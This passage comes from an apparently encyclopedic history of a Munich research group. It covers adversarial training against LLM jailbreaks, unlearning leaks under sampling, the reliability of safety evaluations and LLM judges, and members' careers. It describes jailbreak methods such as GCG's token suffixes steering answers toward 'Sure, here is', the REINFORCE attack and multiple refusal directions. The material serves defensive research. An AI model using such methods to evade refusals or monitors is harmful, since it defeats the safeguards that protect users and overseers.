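With $\beta=0.25$ the target is 2, so the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer should end up about 7.4 times ($e^2$) their value in the original model. Exceeding the target increases the error, which helps keep the model close to the original.

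R2D2's whole training run took about 166 million passes, compared with about 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The paper's headline 299-fold reduction is for CAPO, and the same calculation gives about 708-fold for CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five small open models and tested them on 40 harmful requests with three automatic attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after training. The last two columns give two measures of usefulness, the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered and its score out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

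| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
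| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 100 → 99 | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Resistance to shifted vectors carried over unevenly to attacks in real text. PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral, and CAT did not reduce its success on Phi-3-Mini. The same fine-tuning without shifted vectors did not make models more resistant, so the improvement came from the attacks used in training. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's weakness to shifted vectors and its weakness to GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

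The loss of usefulness depends on the test. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points, and MT-Bench scores fell by up to 1.8 points out of ten. A new test used harmless requests phrased as bluntly as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". An R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them, because it had learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Researchers usually run standard exams without the formatting that marks a chat, which hides this problem. With that formatting, the original Zephyr model refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, and the R2D2 model refused 308, so CAT was only moderately better than R2D2 on this measure.

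### The 2026 successor

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), including Günnemann and Schwinn, explain why CAT generalised poorly. Adversarial training can fail because it misses the worst perturbation near a training prompt or because it uses too few prompts. CAT addresses only the first problem, so a model can resist elaborate attacks and still fail against a simple rewording.

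Their method, DAT, keeps the shifted vectors but supplies far more varied prompts. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text and not only its end, generates 1,000 candidate prompts for each type of harmful request. DAT trains on the 16 most effective. The paper includes a bound on the remaining error,

$$|R_{true}-R_{generated}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where each $R$ is the model's average worst-case error, on real or on generated prompts, $M$ is the largest possible error on one example, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generated prompts differ from real ones. Nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$ for natural language, so the bound explains the design without certifying any model.

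The next table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded, and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model answered. MixAT is a rival method that trains on both shifted vectors and real text.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: any attack | Llama 3 8B: harmless answered | Qwen2.5 14B: any attack | Qwen2.5 14B: harmless answered |
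|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66 | 100 | 75 |
| CAT | 88 | 46 | 93 | 54 |
| MixAT | 77 | 46 | 75 | 39 |
| DAT | 36 | 46 | 18 | 46 |

DAT reduces Llama's helpfulness no more than CAT does, but it reduces Qwen's somewhat more. Its lead comes largely from one of the five attacks, which generates its prompts with the same technique that supplied DAT's training data. On Llama, the other four attacks succeeded against CAT on at most 13% of requests and against DAT on at most 8%, and CAT resisted two of them better. The test requests came from a different collection than the training requests, so DAT had not simply memorised them, but an attack from an unrelated source would have been a fairer test. Two further experiments support the explanation. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the best, resistance to the attack that shares DAT's technique fell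 from 78% to 39%. When they kept the generated prompts but dropped the shifted vectors, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests, as with CAT.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions in a model's internal activity that independently control whether it refuses, and whole cones of directions that all have this effect. Earlier research had suggested that a single direction controlled refusal. A safeguard that monitors or strengthens only one direction may therefore leave others unprotected.

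### Judging many answers instead of one

Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Most tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so yields a single answer. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), presented at ICLR 2025, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn showed how much these tests can miss. Their main case is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reveals particular information.

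Suppose a model leaks the information in a share $p$ of its answers to some question. The chance of seeing no leak in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. If 1,000 answers contain no leak, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%.$$

A model that leaks on average once in 200 answers has a probability of $1-0.995^{1000}$, or about 99%, of leaking at least once in 1,000. A greedy test would detect a leak only if the single most probable answer contained one. For $S$ leaks in $n$ answers, the upper limit on the leak probability is the beta distribution quantile $B(1-\alpha;\,S+1,\,n-S)$, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. For example, three leaks in 1,000 answers give a limit of about 0.8%.

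To account for partial leaks, Scholten and colleagues score each answer between 0 and 1. They bound the probability that an answer exceeds any chosen score by the observed share of answers that do, plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$. With $n = 1{,}024$ answers and 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), the added margin is 3.8 percentage points, so this more flexible bound cannot certify a leak rate as low as 0.3%.

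These are standard statistical tools, and the group had used similar ones for randomized smoothing. Unlike a smoothing certificate, the new bound covers only one fixed input, so a rephrased question needs its own samples.

The researchers tested a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers, which proves that the knowledge was still there. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%, though this does not prove that the leak rate itself was high. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to individual questions. Some unlearning methods with identical greedy results gave very different spreads of answers. When the team put 100 harmful requests to three ordinary chat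 models, sampling also produced more toxic answers than greedy decoding did.

Their remedy adds a training term that lowers the entropy (roughly, the variety) of answers about the forgotten material, and a small opposite term that keeps other answers varied. It also switches the model to greedy decoding when the model is confident enough. At high settings, variety on the forgotten topics falls almost to zero and the leaks under sampling disappear. The model then repeats one safe answer, but this is a weaker guarantee than removing the information from its weights. Scholten and colleagues cite earlier attacks on word vectors that recovered supposedly unlearned material.

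### The argument over how to measure safety

Two position papers from 2025 extend this criticism to the whole field. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) traces errors through each stage of a typical test. Common collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%, wide enough to hide most claimed improvements. The paper lists the 40 requests in Xhonneux's own 2024 paper among the smallest samples. By the same calculation, an attack that fails on all 40 could still have a true success rate as high as 7%.

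Software details add more noise. In experiments by Beyer and colleagues, the same attack on the same model succeeded on anywhere from 71% to 85% of requests, depending on reasonable choices about formatting, filtering and numerical precision. Without the standing instructions that normally precede a chat, it succeeded on 47%. They also compared two popular LLM judges, language models that decide whether another model's answer is harmful, on 5.27 million answers. Success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. The researchers call for larger collections, equal computing budgets for the attacks being compared, several sampled answers per prompt, and a hand check of about 100 answers for each new attack or defence.

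Schwinn and colleagues argue that the problem begins with what researchers choose to measure. A safety test usually combines what a developer wants the model to refuse with how well the model keeps refusing under pressure. For example, some test collections count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although not all developers train their models against it. The researchers propose narrow tasks with a clear right answer. One is to see whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect. Another is to train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input, so that researchers know a successful attack exists and can measure how close each method comes. They also want academics to work on open models, which stay the same between experiments, rather than commercial ones that change without notice.

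The two papers share four authors but differ on the importance of realism. Beyer and colleagues consider existing collections too rigid and want them to resemble real conversations, while Schwinn and colleagues would accept less realism for a clean measurement.

Schwinn and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that simple objectives may miss the harms that matter. Real attackers face filters and monitoring as well as a model, and they look for weaknesses that nobody has defined in advance. Defences for image models that withstood small pixel changes failed against changes of colour or weather. People discovered that simple rewordings worked against language models, which automatic attacks had not revealed. Progress on a narrow task could therefore create false confidence. Schwinn and colleagues reply that their approach is "complementary", and that some work should isolate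 a measurable part of the problem while other work studies the whole. They argue that better search algorithms are the most urgent need and that a simple task is enough to develop them. This answers the objection as long as nobody presents a good score on the narrow task as evidence of safety. CAT's models, for example, resisted the shifted vectors they had trained on, but the 2026 tests still broke them on about nine requests in ten.

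Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own demands. Larger tests cost more and would exclude poorer laboratories, and a small sample is enough when an effect is large. Image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. LLM judges are imperfect, but human labelling is too expensive to replace them.

### Checking the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study by Schwinn and others in Munich and Montreal, measured the judges' errors. The team used 100 harmful requests to run five attacks on four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. One judge, StrongREJECT, flagged answers as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the answer was factually wrong, because the ratings measured attempted compliance. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired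 annotators for the rest. They checked 90 of the annotators' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also reports that the number of answers falls from level 1 to level 5, which fits only this reading.) The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Neither moving the threshold for "harmful" nor averaging the judges helped, and the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

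The comparison with a coin flip applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The test left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. The study also cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because it tested only flagged ones.

Attack success rates, however, depend on the flagged answers, because a single flag normally counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. One of the five attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. On the smallest model it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. This correction can be too harsh when a request has produced several flagged answers, since only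 one of them has to be harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flags per request before declaring a success.

The finding also casts doubt on the group's own results. The REINFORCE attack was among the five attacks, and Hu and colleagues had scored DAT with StrongREJECT at the same threshold a month earlier. False alarms may have inflated the success rates of attacks on both DAT and its rivals, but not necessarily by the same amount. The judge study included no models with special defences.

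The team released two datasets. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges was right, and is meant for developing better judges. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose answers the judges judged most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. That figure will probably be lower on new answers, because the researchers chose the requests by the judges' accuracy on these same answers.

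## Where the members went and who took up their methods, 2020–2026

Zügner, who was first author on the Nettack paper, no longer works on attacks. Gasteiger wrote his dissertation mainly about molecules and now studies the safety of language models. Bojchevski and Schwinn still work on robustness, and Geisler did up to 2025. Charpentier studied uncertainty in Munich and then co-founded a company that makes AI models cheaper to run.

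### Careers in robustness and safety

Bojchevski stayed in Munich as a postdoc after his doctorate, then moved in September 2021 to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute. He told Annabelle Theobald in a 2022 CISPA profile, *It's a small world*, that he wanted to do much more on fairness, privacy, explainability and awareness of uncertainty. In March 2023 he announced that he would join the University of Cologne as a tenured professor. On his homepage, where the latest news is from June 2024, he describes himself as a full professor and head of a research group on trustworthy AI. The university lists robustness certificates and prediction sets, both kinds of guarantee, among the group's subjects.

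A prediction set is a list of classes that contains the correct one with a guaranteed frequency. The usual method, conformal prediction, starts with $n$ labelled examples that the model has not trained on. Each gets a score $s(x,y)$, which is high when the model finds the true class $y$ surprising. The threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, with $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and the set for a new input $x$ is

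$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \tau\}, \qquad \Pr\big(y_{true}\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 labelled papers and a target of 90%, $\tau$ is the 90th smallest score. A paper that is hard for the model to classify might get the set "genetics or neural networks". A poor model still meets the target, but its sets are larger and so less useful.

The two guarantees cover different risks. A robustness certificate can hold for a wrong prediction, whereas a prediction set contains the right answer at a known rate, but only if the new input and the labelled examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Links between nodes make this condition harder to establish, a problem that Soroush Zargarbashi, Simone Antonelli and Bojchevski addressed in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). An attacker who picks the worst change to an input breaks the condition.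 Bojchevski's 2024 work on robust conformal prediction combines certificates with prediction sets, so that the sets keep their guarantee under attacks within a stated limit.

Gasteiger's change of subject was larger. He finished master's degrees in physics and informatics in 2018. The selected work listed by the Technical University of Munich is mostly papers on network designs for graphs and molecules, although he also contributed to the certificates of 2020 and 2021. He then became a research scientist at Google, where he was already interested in the safety and interpretability of advanced models, according to Google Research's *Johannes Gasteiger, né Klicpera*. In 2025 *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* listed him under Google Research, with a note that he had since moved to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

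Gasteiger works on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, at Anthropic, according to his social-media profile, which has posts up to November 2025. In March 2025 he announced a study showing that malicious models can undermine machine-learning research in ways that are hard to detect.

He also writes a free monthly newsletter, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, which selects and summarises new research papers. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 29 issues, the latest covering January 2026. That issue led with activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They can detect jailbreaks using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to have a second language model check each conversation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that apply a probe first.

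Schwinn took his doctorate at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg under Björn Eskofier, then worked there as a postdoctoral researcher and at Bosch on robust computer vision for self-driving cars. He joined Günnemann's group in November 2023, a month after announcing that a workshop would feature their first joint paper on language models. He is now a lecturer at the university, whose team list still included him in the summer semester of 2026. Two more of his papers with Günnemann, one on unlearning and one on attacks that account for random sampling, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, according to ML Anthology's *Schwinn, Leo*.

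Geisler had also worked at Bosch, as a data scientist from 2015 to 2020. He spent five months of 2022 as an intern at Google DeepMind in London. His 2025 publications listed in ML Anthology's *Geisler, Simon* cover the robustness of both graph models and language models, and he co-wrote two of them with Gasteiger and Vincent Cohen-Addad of Google Research. The REINFORCE paper still listed a Munich address for him. The Technical University of Munich now lists him as an alumnus without naming his next employer, and a reported move to Google Research is unconfirmed.

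### Careers in materials and model compression

Zügner joined Microsoft Research AI for Science in 2022, straight after his doctorate. He helped build the architecture of MatterGen, a model that proposes new materials, and adapt the model to design materials with chosen properties. *AI meets materials discovery*, an undated Microsoft article, describes him as a senior researcher and mentions the model's publication in *Nature*, which was in 2025.

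MatterGen is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a crystal structure in small steps. Each step refines the atoms' types and positions and the lattice, the crystal's repeating cell. Researchers can then add small modules and train them on labelled examples to steer the model towards a property, such as a particular band gap, which governs how a material conducts electricity. In the abstract for a 2024 talk, in MultimodalAI'24's *Daniel Zügner*, Zügner reports that MatterGen's structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those of earlier generative models, and more than 15 times closer to a local energy minimum, an arrangement in which the atoms would settle. A companion model, MatterSim, simulates the proposed structures to predict which are viable.

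This research uses the Munich group's other work but does not concern attackers. MatterGen's code adapts GemNet, a graph neural network for molecules that Gasteiger, Florian Becker and Günnemann published in 2021. The bibliography *Daniel Zügner* lists a 2023 paper on adversarial training for graph neural networks, followed by work on materials and on hierarchies in data. Zügner does not appear to have returned to robustness since.

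Charpentier's doctoral work was close to robustness without being about attackers. He wanted models to recognise when they don't know the answer. An ordinary classifier has to divide 100% among its classes even for an input unlike anything in its training data, and it can be confidently wrong. The Posterior Network, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann presented in 2020, estimates how much evidence stands behind each prediction. One neural network compresses an input $x$ into a short vector $z$. For each class $c$, another model, a normalizing flow, estimates the density $p(z\mid c)$, which is high where training examples of that class are common and close to zero far from all of them. The prediction uses

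$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,p(z\mid c), \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_k \alpha_k},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$. The product $N_c\,p(z\mid c)$ acts as a count of similar examples. With two classes and counts of 48 and 0, the model gives the first class 49/50, or 98%. Counts of 40 and 40 give 50% each, because the input is ambiguous although the model has seen many like it. Counts near zero also give about 50% each, but the low total shows that the input is unfamiliar. Earlier methods of this kind needed examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, which the Technical University of Munich summary of the paper calls an unrealistic assumption. The Posterior Network does without them.

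In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Anna-Kathrin Kopetzki, Charpentier, Zügner and others in the group tested how well the uncertainty estimates of the Posterior Network and similar models withstand attacks. Small deliberate changes to the input could make the models treat unfamiliar inputs as familiar, and the uncertainty estimates did not reliably reveal an attack.

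Charpentier then turned to model compression, which reduces the computation a model needs. He founded Pruna AI with Günnemann, Rayan Nait Mazi and John Rachwan, another alumnus of the group. Nait Mazi is chief executive, Rachwan is chief technology officer and Günnemann is chief strategy officer, according to Pruna AI's *About us*. Charpentier is president and chief scientist, according to a 2026 speaker biography, AI Engineer's *Bertrand Charpentier*. In November 2024 the company raised $6.5 million in a round led by EQT Ventures, as Pruna AI (2024) announced. Its open-source software combines several techniques, including pruning, which removes parts of a network, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely. Charpentier, Rachwan and Günnemann worked on pruning together in the 2024 paper *Structurally Prune Anything*. Like MatterGen, the company grew out of Munich research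 on topics other than attacks.

### Outside use of the graph attacks

Citation counts are weak evidence of influence because many papers mention Nettack in their introduction but never run it. The use of a method in software and experiments is easier to check. In 2020 Yaxin Li, Wei Jin, Han Xu and Jiliang Tang at Michigan State University described DeepRobust, a free library of attacks and defences. At the time it covered nine attacks on graph models and four defences, and its code includes Nettack and the meta-learning attack. A survey from the same laboratory, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), used the library to compare methods experimentally.

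DeepRobust also offers common graphs that the meta-learning attack has already altered. These save researchers hours of computation and let them test different defences on identical data. But such tests cannot be adaptive, because the attack is not tailored to the defence being tested.

Several outside groups based defences on the traces that the Munich attacks leave. Negin Entezari and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, noticed that Nettack mainly changes the fine detail of a graph's table of links, not its broad pattern. SVD-GCN, their defence in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), therefore discards that detail before training.

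Jin and colleagues used more of these traces in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Their method, Pro-GNN, trains the classifier and repairs the graph at the same time. It favours a graph with few links, a simple overall pattern and links between similar nodes. When the meta-learning attack changed a quarter of the links in the citation network Cora, Pro-GNN classified about 70% of papers correctly, compared with about 48% for a plain graph convolutional network.

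GNNGuard, by Xiang Zhang and Marinka Zitnik at Harvard (2020), gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes as the network runs. They tested it against the direct and influencer versions of Nettack and against the meta-learning attack, and reported that it outperformed existing defences by 15.3% on average.

All three defences were among the seven retested in 2022, when the usual tests were found to have overstated robustness. The Munich attacks had become a widely used standard test, and one result was a set of defences that suited that test too well. Researchers who reused the attacks unchanged against new defences are more to blame for this than the attacks themselves.

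Some researchers disputed the kind of attacker Nettack assumes. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), Qinkai Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and elsewhere focused on attackers who add new nodes to a graph, because changing links between existing nodes usually requires control over other people's accounts or records. The objection is fair for citation networks, where an attacker can publish a new paper but cannot easily edit an old one's references. It is weaker for social networks where the attacker has hijacked accounts, the case that Nettack's influencer attack represents.

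PyTorch Geometric, one of the main libraries for building graph neural networks, includes the group's 2021 attack on very large graphs in its contributed code. This makes the attack easy to run but does not show how many people run it. The library also supplies the co-author and Amazon shopping networks from *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (2018), by Oleksandr Shchur, Maximilian Mumme, Bojchevski and Günnemann. They compared four well-known network designs and found that the ranking changed sharply depending on which nodes were used for training and which for testing. With equal tuning, simpler designs could beat more elaborate ones. Researchers with no interest in attacks also use these datasets, so this part of the group's evaluation work has probably reached more people than its certificates.

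### Outside responses to the language-model work

The language-model papers are newer, so outside researchers have had less time to build on them. The clearest example of such work is MixAT, which Csaba Dékány and colleagues at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and ETH Zurich published in 2025. They kept CAT's shifted word vectors but argued that these alone leave a model open to attacks in real text. MixAT therefore first rewrites the prompt in words, then shifts the vectors of the rewritten version.

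They also counted a defence as beaten on a request if any of several attacks succeeded. By this measure, attackers succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests against MixAT and on more than 50% against earlier defences. In 2026, Hu and colleagues in Munich used the same strict measure with other attacks and models, and succeeded on about three quarters of requests. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but the large gap shows how much a defence's score depends on which attacks researchers choose.

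Outside work also supports the 2024 finding by Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn that greedy decoding can hide leaks after unlearning. In *Leak@k*, Hadi Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how likely supposedly forgotten information is to reappear among $k$ randomly sampled answers. They tested more methods than the Munich study did and found that almost all existing unlearning methods failed.

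### What the group took from others

The group's best-known criticism of graph defences was based on adaptive testing, a method that came from research on images. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried, inadequately, to test them adaptively. The Munich researchers applied this lesson to graphs in their retest two years later, for which they had to devise new attacks.

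The group also began researching automated jailbreaks after others had started. Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, the attack that most later work builds on, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps single tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a fixed agreeable phrase, such as "Sure, here is". A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had shown in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that automatic attacks on text missed harmful inputs that a brute-force search could find. Schwinn and his co-authors later made this weakness central to their argument about safety tests.

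The REINFORCE attack combines these outside ideas. It keeps GCG's way of proposing new tokens but changes the goal of the search. Tramèr and colleagues had advised that an attack's objective should be consistent, so that a higher score always means a stronger attack. GCG's objective, the chance that the model begins its answer with a fixed agreeable phrase, is not consistent. In one example in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, that chance rose above 60%, but the model then finished its answer harmlessly. The new attack samples complete answers, has an LLM judge score how harmful they are, and steers the search towards prompts that produce higher scores. It does this with a method also called REINFORCE, from a 1992 paper on reinforcement learning by Ronald Williams.

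In CAT, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues applied an existing method, training on shifted word vectors, to refusals in chat models. Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow had used it to train text classifiers in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, first published in 2016. In March 2024, two months before CAT appeared, Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed shifting a model's internal activity during training, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.
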